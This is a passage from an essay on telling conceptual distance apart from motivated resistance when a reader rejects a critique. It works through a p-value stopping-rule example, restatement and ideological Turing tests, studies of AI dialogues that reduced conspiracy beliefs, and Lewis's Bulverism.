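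2. An untranslatable language would express a scheme only if it organised the world or fitted the evidence. But to organise anything, as one tidies a cupboard, its speakers would need words for separate things, and we could begin translating those words. And fitting all possible evidence is just being true.
3. So a wholly different scheme would be a language whose sentences are largely true but which we cannot translate.
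4. We understand truth in another language only through translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a definition of truth for German to yield results like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", in which the last three words translate the German.
5. So we can make no sense of a language that is largely true but untranslatable, or of a wholly different scheme.
6. We can't clearly identify a partly different scheme either. We work out what strangers mean and what they believe from the same utterances, and can do so only by assuming that they are right about most things. Nothing then forces us to blame the remaining oddities on their concepts rather than on their beliefs.

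Davidson illustrates the last premise with two friends watching a ketch sail by. Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the second mast stands in a different place. One friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what the other calls a ketch. If his eyesight is good and the boat is close, the second explanation is more charitable.

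The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. Tarski needed a translation into the language used to state the definition, and that language can grow. English speakers couldn't have translated a sentence about likelihood functions in 1850, but they can now because statisticians added the vocabulary. If "translatable" means translatable into our language once we have added to it, Davidson's conclusion allows for long periods in which people fail to understand each other. If it means translatable into the words we already have, it's hard to see why being unable to say something yet would prevent it from being true.

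Kuhn disputed the first premise in a 1983 paper that distinguished translating a language from learning it. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning bodies released a substance called phlogiston. A historian can say what a chemist was referring to in a given passage, but no modern word can replace "phlogiston" in every passage. He has to learn the word together with the chemists' words for "element" and "principle", much as a child learns a first language. He can then understand the texts and teach others to read them, even though he still has no word-for-word translation.

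Davidson rightly remarks that Kuhn describes the science of earlier periods well in modern English. But Kuhn had to spend months learning before he could do it, and his readers need pages of explanation before the old sentences make sense. Together, these points suggest that a critique is unlikely to be impossible for a reader to understand, but could easily take him weeks. Davidson's argument is about whole languages, so it doesn't show that Ben already has the particular concept Ana is using.

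### Different standards

A reader can understand every word and step of an argument and still not see why it should persuade him. Yudkowsky's main example is of this kind, although he describes it as a matter of steps. A biologist tells a layman that evolution is the simplest explanation of the living world. This would impress a physicist, who has learned from the history of physics to respect simple theories. The layman finds it an interesting remark, but one that would be of little use in office politics or in fixing a car. He needs to see cases in which the simpler theory predicted better, and some explanation of why, rather than hear the claim repeated more slowly.

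A person can understand a standard without accepting it. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity predicted the planets' orbits very accurately but did not explain how the sun could pull on them across empty space. Gottfried Leibniz objected that a proper explanation would describe a mechanism. He had invented calculus independently and could follow Newton's mathematics as well as anyone, and he knew what Newton was offering in place of a mechanism. The two disagreed about what physics should provide, and no significant conceptual distance remained between them on this point.

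Such disagreements are open to argument. Kuhn thought that scientists share values, including accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but differ over how to apply and weigh them. Enough accuracy can impress someone who ranks mechanism above it, as it eventually impressed most physicists. But Ana needs to know whether Ben is unaware of her standard or knows it and prefers his own.

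### Nine heads and three tails

Ana's objection involves steps, a concept and a standard, which are easier to separate using the usual coin-tossing example. *The likelihood principle*, a textbook chapter, traces it to a 1976 paper by Lindley and Phillips. Someone tosses a coin and gets nine heads and three tails. To test whether the coin is fair or favours heads, he calculates a one-sided p value, which counts only results at least as favourable to heads as his own.

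He might have planned to toss the coin twelve times. Then the results to count are those with nine or more heads. If the coin is fair, twelve tosses can produce 4,096 equally likely sequences, of which 220 have nine heads, 66 have ten, 12 have eleven and 1 has twelve.

Or he might have planned to keep tossing until the third tail. Then we count the results with nine or more heads before the third tail. These occur when the first eleven tosses include at most two tails. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven tosses, 1 has no tails, 11 have one and 55 have two.

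| Plan | Calculation | One-sided p value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after twelve tosses | (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 299 / 4,096 | 0.073 |
| Stop at the third tail | (1 + 11 + 55) / 2,048 = 67 / 2,048 | 0.033 |

With the customary cutoff of 0.05, the same tosses are significant under the second plan and not under the first.

Suppose the last toss was a tail, as the second plan requires. If the coin is fair, the exact order of heads and tails then had a probability of 1 in 4,096 under either plan. The p value is 299 / 4,096 under the first plan and 134 / 4,096 under the second. The difference of 165 consists of the orders with nine heads and three tails that end in a head. Those could have occurred under the first plan but not under the second, because the third tail would already have ended the tossing. These 165 orders are the clearest example of "data he never observed", since none of them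 occurred, yet they alone decide whether the result is significant.

### Why Ana thinks the plan should not matter

Ana would start by assuming that the coin is either fair or lands heads three times out of four. The exact sequence has a probability of (1/2)^12 if the coin is fair and (3/4)^9 × (1/4)^3 if it is biased. Dividing the second by the first gives 19,683 / 4,096, or about 4.8. If she first thought the two equally probable, she now gives the biased coin odds of 4.8 to 1, or a probability of about 83 percent.

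She could ignore the order and use the probability of getting nine heads and three tails. She would then multiply both numbers by 220 under the first plan, because 220 orders give this result, and by 55 under the second. Either way, the multiplier is the same for both coins and cancels when she divides, so the plan doesn't affect her odds.

Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, proves this in general. Let E and E* be results from two experiments, and suppose that P(E | H) = k × P(E* | H) for every hypothesis H under consideration, where k is the same positive number each time. Bayes' theorem gives

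P(H | E) = P(H) × k × P(E* | H) / Σ [P(Hᵢ) × k × P(E* | Hᵢ)]

where Σ means the sum over all the hypotheses. The k above the line cancels the k below it, which leaves P(H | E*). The likelihood principle, in the version Steel favours, adds that two such results support each hypothesis equally.

Steel points out that Bayes' theorem implies only that the posteriors are equal. To conclude that the evidence is equally strong, Ana also needs the premise that results which lead to the same posterior give the same support. Some measures of support that Bayesians have proposed violate this premise. Steel defends it by considering how evidence should bear on decisions. Most Bayesians probably take it for granted, so Ana may have left it out of her account without noticing.

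### Why Ben's methods make the plan matter

In 1959 statisticians argued about stopping rules at a meeting whose proceedings appeared as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). Peter Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios do not depend on the stopping rule, but he counted this against them. He worried that a man might keep collecting data until he had moved far enough from the hypothesis he wanted to reject, and said of such a case, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that."

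Suppose Ben's technique does nothing, and he tests it at five equally spaced points as data come in, stopping the first time p falls below 0.05. He will report an effect about 14 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. If he keeps testing indefinitely, he is certain to report one eventually. Errors like these are why Mayo and Hand take into account results that did not occur. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* compares leaving the stopping rule out of a frequentist analysis to making up data. Ben may have heard a similar accusation in Ana's remark.

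Leonard Savage answered Armitage with the example of an urn holding four balls, either three red and one black or three black and one red. An experimenter who wants you to believe the urn is mostly red draws a ball, puts it back and repeats until the likelihood ratio in favour of mostly red exceeds 10. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3, so he needs three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, his chance of ever reaching that lead is only 1 in 27, however long he keeps drawing. More generally, given your prior, his chance of raising the odds on a false hypothesis tenfold is at most one in ten.

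The guarantee depends on the prior. When the quantity can take any value, the guarantee holds only on average over the values you thought possible, and Savage granted that an experimenter could almost certainly fool you about some of them. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* finds difficulties when researchers use default priors, but not when they use priors they really believe.

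At the same meeting, Savage recalled that when he learned the stopping-rule principle from George Barnard in 1952, he thought it a scandal that a professional could advance an idea "so patently wrong". By 1959 he could hardly believe that people resisted an idea "so patently right". Barnard had meanwhile drawn back. He now held that the stopping rule is irrelevant when a statistician is choosing among specified hypotheses, but relevant when checking whether the data agree with a single one. Both men understood the mathematics, and each might once have found the other's later view hard to believe.

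Barnard's distinction also identifies the idea Ben needs, that evidence is a comparison between hypotheses. Ben has only ever tested one hypothesis, that his technique does nothing. Any exact result is improbable on that hypothesis, so its probability alone tells him little, and he adds the probabilities of more extreme results to get a number he can interpret. Ana's multipliers cancel only because she divides the probability of the data on one hypothesis by their probability on another. Until Ben thinks of evidence as a comparison, he has no reason to expect anything to cancel, and her complaint about unobserved results sounds to him like a complaint about arithmetic. Once he does, he can see what she objects to, though he may still side with Armitage.

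### Taking away the word "evidence"

Ana and Ben might by now suspect that they mean different things by "evidence" and have no real dispute. William James told of campers who quarrelled over whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk and, as the man circles the tree, moves to keep the trunk between them. James told the campers that the answer depends on what they mean by "going round". The man does go round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being first in front of it, then to one side, then behind it. Once the campers separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to disagree about.

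In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to test whether a dispute is verbal. The two sides try to state, without the suspect word, some disagreement that was part of the original one. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal, and if they can, it was at least partly about something else. A related technique is to replace the word with a separate term for each meaning, such as "evidence-1" and "evidence-2", and ask what each side thinks about both.

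Ana and Ben can try this with the coin. They agree that the tosses raise the odds on the biased coin by a factor of 4.8 whatever the plan was, and that an experimenter who stops at the first p value below 0.05 will be wrong too often. David Cox made a similar point in 1959 when he said that the Bayesian avoids depending on the sampling rule by answering a somewhat different question from the usual one. To that extent, Ana and Ben have been talking past each other.

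But suppose a colleague is deciding whether to use Ben's technique and asks if he should find out when Ben planned to stop collecting data. Ana says he needn't if he trusts his prior and has all the data. Ben says he must, because a number deserves less trust if it comes from a procedure that often misleads. They still disagree, though neither has used the word "evidence". Their remaining disagreement is about standards, specifically whether to judge a method by how it handles the data in hand or by how often it would go wrong.

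The method works only if someone notices which word to forbid, which may be the hard part when the word is shared and familiar. Chalmers also allows that some disputes reach bedrock, where the parties have no simpler terms for restating them. The colleague's question contained the word "should," which may have no simpler equivalent.

### When "you lack the concepts" protects a doctrine

People can say "you lack the concepts" even when their own concepts are worthless. An astrologer, for example, can tell a sceptic that he would find a horoscope convincing if he had studied the houses and aspects. In 2006 the biologist P. Z. Myers satirised this move as the Courtier's Reply, in which a courtier complains that the child who called the emperor naked has not read the learned treatises on the emperor's boots and hat. Myers was mocking those who said Richard Dawkins had no business criticising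 religion without studying theology.

A reader can reject a doctrine without mastering it if his objection concerns something its technical concepts presuppose. The courtier may be right that the child hasn't read the treatises, but that doesn't answer the child, because nothing in them bears on whether the emperor is wearing clothes. Similarly, the astrologer's houses and aspects would matter only if horoscopes predicted something, and a sceptic can check that without learning what the terms mean.

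The same test can also support the person who says it. If Ben replies to Ana that the chance of larger differences is obviously relevant because his software includes it, he really does lack something, and she can show where in his reply what he lacks would make a difference.

A critic who tells a reader that he lacks a concept should name it and explain it starting from things he already accepts. For example, she could ask him to compare how probable his coin tosses would be with a fair coin and with a biased one, rather than just telling him to read more statistics. She should also explain how the concept changes his objection. If the objection would be just as good after he learned the concept, his not knowing it is irrelevant.

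The explanation can be long, because some ideas take months to learn. Kuhn would have been wrong to give up on Aristotle after an afternoon. But a reader can't spend months on every doctrine whose followers promise it will eventually make sense. A critic who asks for that much time should offer something useful early, such as a problem the reader cares about and can solve with the first part of what he has learned. The coin example gives Ana such a problem, since anyone who can add fractions can check within minutes that the p value changes with the plan.

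She must also allow that Ben might learn the concept and still disagree. If she counts only agreement as proof that he has understood, she rules out any informed critic of her view, and nothing he says could count against her diagnosis. She needs another test of understanding, such as whether he can work out the likelihood ratio in a new case. Agreement among people who finished the course is also weak support, because those who found the early lessons unconvincing are likely to have dropped out. Some statisticians, including Armitage, plainly understand the concepts and reject her conclusion, which should make her less confident that Ben would agree if he understood.

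Ben can make the same charge against Ana. If she has never worked out how often an experimenter who stops at the first good result will be wrong, she lacks an idea she needs to follow his defence of p values, and he should show her the calculation.

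## Tests for telling the two apart

To learn more about why Ben doesn't see her objection, Ana can ask him to restate it, teach him a concept she thinks he lacks, or see how he treats a similar argument for his own side. The table gives the most likely result of six such tests under each of the five explanations. The entries are tendencies, and several rest on common sense rather than experiments.

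| Test | Unclear writing | Conceptual distance | Prior-driven resistance | Text-belief consistency effect | Motivated resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben restates the critique | Fails or guesses | Fails at the missing concept | Succeeds | Gets the gist but misses implications | Succeeds, or distorts it |
| Ana teaches the concept | Little change | Clear improvement | He already had it | Some improvement | Uses it elsewhere but not here |
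| Ben reads an argument of the same form for his own side | Just as unclear | Just as unclear | Finds it more convincing | Follows it better | Finds it clearer and more convincing |
| Ben judges the reasoning before he knows where it leads | Still unclear | Still unclear | Rates it higher | Follows it better | Rates it higher |
| Readers with no stake restate the critique | Nobody can | Only those who share Ana's framework can | Most can | Those without firm views can | Most can |
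| Ben says which step fails | Can't find the steps | Names a word or a gap | Disputes a premise and gives a reason | Overlooks a step he could follow elsewhere | Changes his objection when she answers it |

The columns for prior-driven and motivated resistance are very similar, as we would expect if the two produce the same observable behavior. These tests are better at showing whether Ben understands the critique than why he rejects it, so ruling out conceptual distance doesn't establish that his resistance is motivated.

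### Asking for a restatement

In the restatement test, Ana asks Ben to restate her critique in a way she accepts as accurate. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport recommended something similar around 1960, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett later made it a rule for critics. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, points out that people often confuse Dennett's rule, which asks only for a clear and fair version of an opponent's argument, with "steel-manning", which means improving the argument.

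Suppose Ben tells his critic, "You think I made up some of my data." He has clearly misunderstood her. But suppose he says, "My p value includes the chance of bigger differences that I didn't get. That chance depends on when I planned to stop collecting data, and you think evidence shouldn't depend on my plans." He then understands the main steps of her argument, so unclear writing or missing concepts probably aren't why he remains unconvinced. He may have good reasons to disagree, or he may just not want her to be right.

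A failed restatement is harder to interpret, because every explanation except prior-driven resistance can easily produce one. Ana shouldn't treat it as a sign of bad faith.

A good restatement can also mislead her. Ben may be repeating her phrases without understanding them, so she should ask him about a new case, such as what would happen to the p value if someone got the same scores but had planned to stop at a different point. He may also have improved on what she said, which Younis calls an "iron man", a term from the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey for a distortion that makes an argument stronger. If Ana had only a slogan, she might gladly accept Ben's version as what she had meant. She can guard against this by writing out her argument before she hears his.

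Ana is not an impartial judge either. She can reject every version Ben offers because the wording sounds wrong to her, or because accepting one would mean admitting that someone who understands her still disagrees. Listing beforehand what a correct restatement must contain would help, as would letting a colleague decide.

Ben has some incentive to restate her view fairly even if he only wants to win. Younis had people read short exchanges about charitable giving, and the readers found speakers who misrepresented their opponents less trustworthy and less reasonable.

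### The ideological Turing test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a harder test with outside judges on Econlib (2011). In his "ideological Turing test", a person tries to pass for a supporter of a view he rejects, much as a computer in Alan Turing's original test tries to pass for a human in a written conversation. Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. Caplan offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan thought passing was a sign of objectivity, but warned that a fair comparison requires people from the same field.

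The judges also mustn't know who they are judging. When the law professor Ilya Somin wrote a set of liberal arguments, more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) attributes this partly to readers already knowing he was a libertarian. Because Ana knows that Ben wrote the restatement, she may likewise find fault with wording she would accept from a friend.

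Researchers who have scored people on such tests have had mixed results. Econlib also describes a 1972 study by Dawes, Singer and Lemons, who asked supporters and opponents of the Vietnam War to write statements that typical members of each side would endorse. Each side rejected statements written for it by its opponents more often than those written by its own members. In *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans gave American partisans an incentive to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, but they did it poorly.

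*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) reports better results from 600 people in Britain, who gave three reasons for their own position and three for the opposite one on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with the reasons without knowing who wrote them. An imitation passed if the side it imitated agreed with it at least as much as with its own members' reasons on average, rounded to the nearest point on a seven-point scale. About 54 percent of imitations passed on vaccines, 65 percent on Brexit and 71 percent on veganism.

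The standard for passing was sometimes low. Non-vegans rated their own side's reasons only 4.49 on average, so a vegan could pass with a reason that non-vegans neither agreed nor disagreed with. When Brand and colleagues counted only ratings of "agree" or "strongly agree", the vegans' pass rate fell from 71 to 32 percent. The researchers had also removed sarcasm and insults before showing the reasons to the raters. People who said they often read about the topic or discussed it with opponents did no better than others. This suggests that Ana can't infer from how many such arguments Ben has had that he understands her.

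Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study by Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols that used whole statements instead of single reasons. They asked 902 Americans to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and randomly told half of them to argue for the party they didn't support. Another 746 people tried to pick out the fakes and did no better than chance, even when judging statements supposedly written by members of their own party. The strongest partisans pretended as well as everyone else.

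This test may have been too easy, because anyone who follows the news can repeat a party's slogans. One reader of the post objected that a real Turing test would let the judges ask questions. A statistical model did classify about 70 percent of the statements correctly, so the statements differed in ways that people missed.

Caplan's test is also limited for Ana's purpose because Ben could sound like a Bayesian without understanding one. He might produce 100 convincing words about the folly of p values and still be unable to explain why the multipliers in the coin example cancel. Ana would learn more from the ordinary restatement test, followed by a question about a new case.

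### Teaching the concept and testing again

If Ana thinks Ben lacks the concept of evidence as a comparison between hypotheses, she can teach it and see what changes. She should begin with an example he has no reason to care about, such as the coin, and have him work out the likelihood ratio for a new set of tosses. If he can do that, she should return to his own p value and ask him to restate her objection.

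If he now gets it right, he probably did lack the concept, even if he sides with Armitage in the end.

If Ben can apply the concept to coins but seems unable to apply it to his own paper, conceptual distance becomes a weaker explanation. But people often have trouble applying a new idea in an unfamiliar setting, and an experiment with two groups is more complicated than twelve tosses. Ana can check by asking him about a stranger's experiment that resembles his. If he has no trouble with that one, the complexity of his own experiment isn't what stops him.

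If Ben can't do the exercise at all, Ana has learned little about his motives. She may be a bad teacher, the concept may take weeks to learn, or Ben may not have tried because he expects to dislike the lesson's conclusion. She could offer him another teacher, ideally someone who defends p values.

Teaching also gives Ben more time with the critique and perhaps a friendlier conversation, either of which could help someone who already had the concept. Ideally, Ana would compare him with a similar reader who spent an hour on the critique without the lesson, but Ben is the only reader she has.

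### Changing the conclusion

Ana can also show Ben an argument that has the same form as her critique but supports his side. She could put her critique this way: "The p value depends on results that did not occur. Those results aren't data. So the p value is a poor measure of the evidence." A matching argument against her would be: "A Bayesian's posterior depends on what she believed before the experiment. Those beliefs aren't data. So the posterior is a poor measure of the evidence." If Ben says the second argument is obviously right but can't make sense of the first, their shared form can't be what confuses him.

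*Susceptibility to poor arguments* asked people to evaluate badly justified arguments on five topics, including nuclear power and euthanasia. Participants found it harder to recognise a poor argument when it supported their own view. For example, supporters of legalising cannabis were more lenient towards the argument that it should be legal because its opponents invent horror stories. In nine of the ten sets of arguments, attitudes predicted people's ratings better than measures of their thinking ability did.

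Two arguments of the same form can differ in quality. Ana could answer the argument against her by saying that the likelihood ratio in the coin example was 4.8 whatever anyone believed beforehand. Ben may also have heard the complaint about priors many times, which would make it easier to follow. His prior beliefs may also justify more suspicion of Ana's argument than of the one against her.

Ana will learn more if she asks him to restate both arguments. If he can restate both but accepts only the favorable one, either his beliefs or his wishes could be the reason. If he accepts the favorable one without being able to restate it, he tolerates obscurity when he likes the conclusion.

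She can also ask whether he accepts a principle before he knows what it implies, much as Celniker and Ditto asked people to rate studies before seeing the results. She might ask, "If two people toss a coin and get the same sequence, should their private plans about when to stop affect what we conclude about the coin?" Ben may well say no, and then change his mind when he learns that p values depend on such plans.

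Changing his mind would look suspicious, but it can be reasonable. If a plausible principle turns out to conflict with a method that has worked well, the principle may be the one to reject. Ana should ask what changed his mind. If he says that ignoring the plan would let experimenters mislead people, he has given a reason she can examine. She should also tell him beforehand that she intends to apply his answer to a real dispute, or he may feel tricked.

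### Asking other readers and going step by step

Ana can give the critique to a few people who have no stake in Ben's paper, some who share her framework and some who share his. She should ask them to restate the critique rather than just say whether it is clear. If nobody can restate it, she should rewrite it. If only the Bayesians can, the critique probably relies on concepts that Ben's colleagues lack. If Ben's colleagues can restate it too, his difficulty probably comes from something more particular to him than his training.

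Bayesian readers may fill gaps in Ana's argument from their own knowledge and restate an argument that isn't on the page. Psychologists who use p values may have no stake in this paper but a large one in the method, so they aren't neutral about her conclusion. She could look for readers from a field that rarely uses either method, but they would need more teaching before they could read the critique. Three colleagues from the same department also provide less evidence than they seem to, because they probably learned the same things from the same people.

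Going through the argument one step at a time takes less effort and is often more useful. Ana can number the steps, as in the six-line version of her argument, and ask Ben which one he doesn't accept or can't follow. If he asks why the plan for collecting data affects the p value, he is missing the second step, and she can explain it. If he says the fifth step is false because a measure of evidence should also protect against misleading procedures, he understands her argument and disagrees with it.

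Motivated resistance seems more likely if Ben objects to one step, drops the objection when Ana answers it, and then raises another, without becoming less confident in his conclusion. But an honest person who is sure that a conclusion is false will also assume that one of the steps is wrong, and may need several tries to find it, as most people do with a proof that 1 equals 2. Ben's stated objections may not be his real ones, so Ana could ask, "If I answered this, would you change your mind?" If Ben says no, they should discuss what would.

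### Testing the critic

So far Ana has assumed that she has an argument and can express it. She should test this too, because people tend to overestimate how well they can justify their views.

In *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, Fisher and Keil asked people online to rate how well they could justify their positions on 20 controversial topics, from 1 ("very poorly") to 7 ("very well"). Participants then wrote the best arguments they could on four of the topics and rated themselves again after each one. Before this, they had practised rating other people's arguments, and Fisher and Keil excluded those who did it badly. Among the remaining 95, the average self-rating fell from 4.40 before writing to 3.72 afterwards.

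Even these lower ratings were too generous. Fisher and Keil asked 27 other people to rate 36 of the arguments. The writers had rated these arguments 4.03 on average, and the judges rated them 3.31. People who cared more about the topics rated their own ability higher before writing (a correlation of 0.45) and after (0.38). But the judges' ratings showed no clear sign that people who cared more wrote better arguments, though with only 36 arguments, the study could have missed a modest difference.

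Earlier researchers found no drop in confidence after tasks involving some other kinds of knowledge, such as facts and procedures. Fisher and Keil cite this finding against the possibility that people are simply more confident before any task than after it. People do show a similar illusion when they explain how things work. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that someone asked how a toilet works may be surprised at how hard it is to explain.

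Fisher and Keil tried several ways to correct the illusion. It persisted when participants listed pros and cons, and when they first wrote about a time their intuition had been wrong. In another version, participants wrote arguments for the opposing side before rating how well they could defend their own. Caring more about a topic then no longer reliably went with higher confidence (the correlation fell to 0.16). But average confidence didn't fall, and participants still lowered their ratings from 4.20 to 3.47 after writing their own arguments.

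These participants were rating how well their arguments justified a position, not how clear they were. But a person can easily misjudge both. If Ana has never written out the steps from "data he never observed" to "poor measure of evidence", she may feel her argument is complete when she has only its beginning and end. Like the speakers in Beijing, she would probably also overestimate how much of it Ben took in.

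Before Ana concludes that Ben is resisting, she should therefore write out her argument in full and ask someone else to find the gaps. She should also try to restate Ben's defence of p values in terms he accepts. If she can't, she can't claim that he has no good answer. Finally, she can consider how she would react to an equally short and cryptic remark against Bayesian methods. If she would call it confused, she has no reason to blame Ben for saying the same of hers.

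### When a tailored explanation changes people's minds

Belief in conspiracy theories is a standard example of motivated resistance. Many psychologists have proposed that people hold such beliefs because the beliefs satisfy a need, such as the need for certainty, control or feeling unique. If so, evidence should do little to change them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had just never heard a good answer to their particular reasons.

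The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Participants then had a written conversation with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers gave the model each person's theory and reasons, and told it to argue against them. A control group talked to the same model about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. The conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes on average.

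In the first study, with 774 people, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In a second, larger study, the difference was 12.3 points. The effect in the first study was just as large two months later. It was smaller, at 5.8 points, but still statistically significant among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true.

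Many of these people could be persuaded, contrary to the assumption that their desire to believe made persuasion impossible. If earlier attempts had failed, a likely reason is that they didn't address what the believers actually thought. Costello and colleagues also found that the conversations had no significant effect on participants whose theory was true, which suggests that people were responding to the evidence and not just to a persuasive manner. This is weak support, because only about 1 in 80 participants had named a true theory.

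The result doesn't show that motives played no part. Nearly three quarters of the treatment group in the first study still thought their theory was more likely true than not. Motives may have slowed the change without preventing it, which could explain why people who considered their theory important changed their minds less. But those people may also have had more evidence for it, or stronger priors. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, which committed activists might have refused.

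Follow-up studies have tested other explanations. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on people being able to back down in front of a machine without losing face. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted through most of the changes.

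Another experiment provides some evidence that tailoring matters. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a study of 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attempt was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. People who discussed their theory with a model believed it 0.38 standard deviations less than people who read a fixed fact sheet or discussed something else. The conversation was also longer and more engaging than a fact sheet, which could account for some of the difference.

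The method has also reduced beliefs long connected to prejudice, as Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The same research group's list of studies, *Human-AI dialogue research* by Rand, Pennycook and Costello, includes work on climate scepticism and parents' concerns about HPV vaccination.

None of these researchers tried to teach a missing concept, and the model mostly supplied facts and alternative explanations, so the experiments are better evidence about prior-driven resistance than about conceptual distance. Ana can still copy the method by asking Ben why he trusts p values and then answering his reasons instead of repeating her own. If his view changes, she was wrong to think that nothing could change it. If it doesn't, she still can't tell whether her answers were poor, his reasons were good or he didn't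 want to listen.

### Combining the results

No single test is decisive, so Ana needs to combine several. Suppose she considers only conceptual distance and motivated resistance, and starts with even odds. As with the two coins, she multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio for each result, which here is the probability of that result if the cause is conceptual distance, divided by its probability if the cause is motivated resistance.

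The probabilities in this example are invented. Ana teaches Ben the concept, and he then restates her objection correctly. She thinks the probability of this was 0.7 if he had only lacked the concept and 0.35 if he had been resisting, because learning the concept wouldn't remove his motive to resist. Starting from even odds, she gets 1 × 0.7 / 0.35 = 2, or 2 to 1 in favor of conceptual distance, a probability of about 67 percent.

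She then shows him an equally obscure argument in favour of p values, and he accepts it immediately. She gives this a probability of 0.3 if obscurity was his difficulty and 0.6 if he accepts whatever suits him. The odds become 2 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 1, so the two explanations are equally likely again. Either test alone would have made her think she knew more than she did.

This calculation treats the two results as independent, but they may not be, because the lesson might also have helped Ben understand the second argument. His probability of accepting it might then have been 0.55 even if distance had been his only problem. The odds of distance after both tests would be 2 × 0.55 / 0.6, or about 1.8 to 1, which is a probability of 65 percent instead of 50. Ana could avoid the problem by showing him the second argument before the lesson.

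Ben could also have both problems. Suppose Ana starts by giving equal chances to distance alone, motive alone and both together. If he both lacked the concept and wanted her to be wrong, she might give him a 0.5 chance of restating the objection after the lesson and a 0.6 chance of accepting the friendly argument. If she again treats the results as independent, the probability of getting both is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for distance alone, 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 for motive alone, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for both together. Dividing each by the total of 0.72 gives 29, 29 and 42 percent, so the results that seemed to cancel out now favour the explanation that he has both problems.

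A complete calculation would also include Ben's prior beliefs, which could lead him to accept the friendly argument as readily as a motive would. Ana can't measure any of these probabilities well, and if she is annoyed with Ben, she may choose numbers that make him look bad. The calculation is mainly useful for showing her which assumptions matter. Writing down the numbers before each test would at least stop her from adjusting them to fit the result.

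### Applying the tests to oneself

Ben can use most of these tests without waiting for Ana, and he knows things she doesn't, such as whether he looked up the unfamiliar term. But he shouldn't rely on asking himself whether he is biased, because people notice bias in others much more readily than in themselves. He needs tests whose results don't depend on how he feels about the critique.

The easiest test is to write a restatement of Ana's objection and send it to her. He shouldn't trust his own opinion of it, because in the experiment with Democrats and Republicans, writers' predictions of how convincing their statements would be had no relation to how convincing readers found them. Even a bad restatement will be useful, because Ana can correct a specific mistake more easily than she can respond to "I don't see the objection."

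A reader can mark the first sentence he can't follow and spend ten minutes trying to understand it. If he keeps putting this off but readily looks up terms in papers he likes, that is some evidence that his resistance is motivated. He may just be busy or expect the effort to be wasted, so he should compare this with how he treats other critiques of similar length and difficulty.

To test whether the conclusion is affecting his judgment, he can imagine that the same reasoning supported p values and ask whether he would still call it unclear. This is a weak test, since he already knows which answer would make him look fair. A better test is to find a real argument for his own side that is just as short and technical, and try to restate that too. If he can't, he has been accepting arguments he doesn't understand, and should be less confident in his view of Ana's argument.

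Ben should also write down what would change his mind before he reads her reply. If she provides it and he asks for something else, he will at least have to explain why. If he can restate her critique to her satisfaction but still rejects it, he should stop calling it unclear and tell her which premise he thinks is false.

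## Explaining an opponent's view by motives

Suppose Ana has tried several of these tests and now believes that Ben understands her objection but rejects it to protect his own papers. If she says so, she is psychologizing, which means explaining an opponent's view by motives or biases, instead of or as well as answering the argument. She may be right about his motives without having learned anything about p values.

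Psychologizing overlaps with some better-known mistakes. One is the ad hominem attack, a remark about a person that takes the place of a reply to his argument. "Ben is a hack" is ad hominem, but it doesn't explain why he trusts p values. "Ben trusts p values because his papers depend on them" offers an explanation, and it is ad hominem only if Ana uses it instead of a reply.

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false by its origin, and that origin may not involve motives. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Someone who rejected the structure for that reason would commit the genetic fallacy without attributing any motive to Kekulé.

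In a 1940s essay, C. S. Lewis described people who assume that a man is wrong and go straight on to explain how he became so silly (passage reprinted in Futility Closet, 2023). He called this habit Bulverism, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his mother tell his father that he believed a theorem about triangles only because he was a man. Lewis argued that the claim should be checked first. If a man says he has a large bank balance and you suspect wishful thinking, you have to add up the figures before considering his wishes, which matter only if the figures are wrong and may then explain the error.

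In another line from the essay, quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis says Bulverism tries to show that the other man has causes for his belief while we have reasons. Most people have both. Ben may have learned p values because his supervisor used them and kept using them because journals accept them. He may also have a reason, if he shares Armitage's worry about experimenters who stop when they like the result. Ana could describe all the causes correctly without answering that worry.

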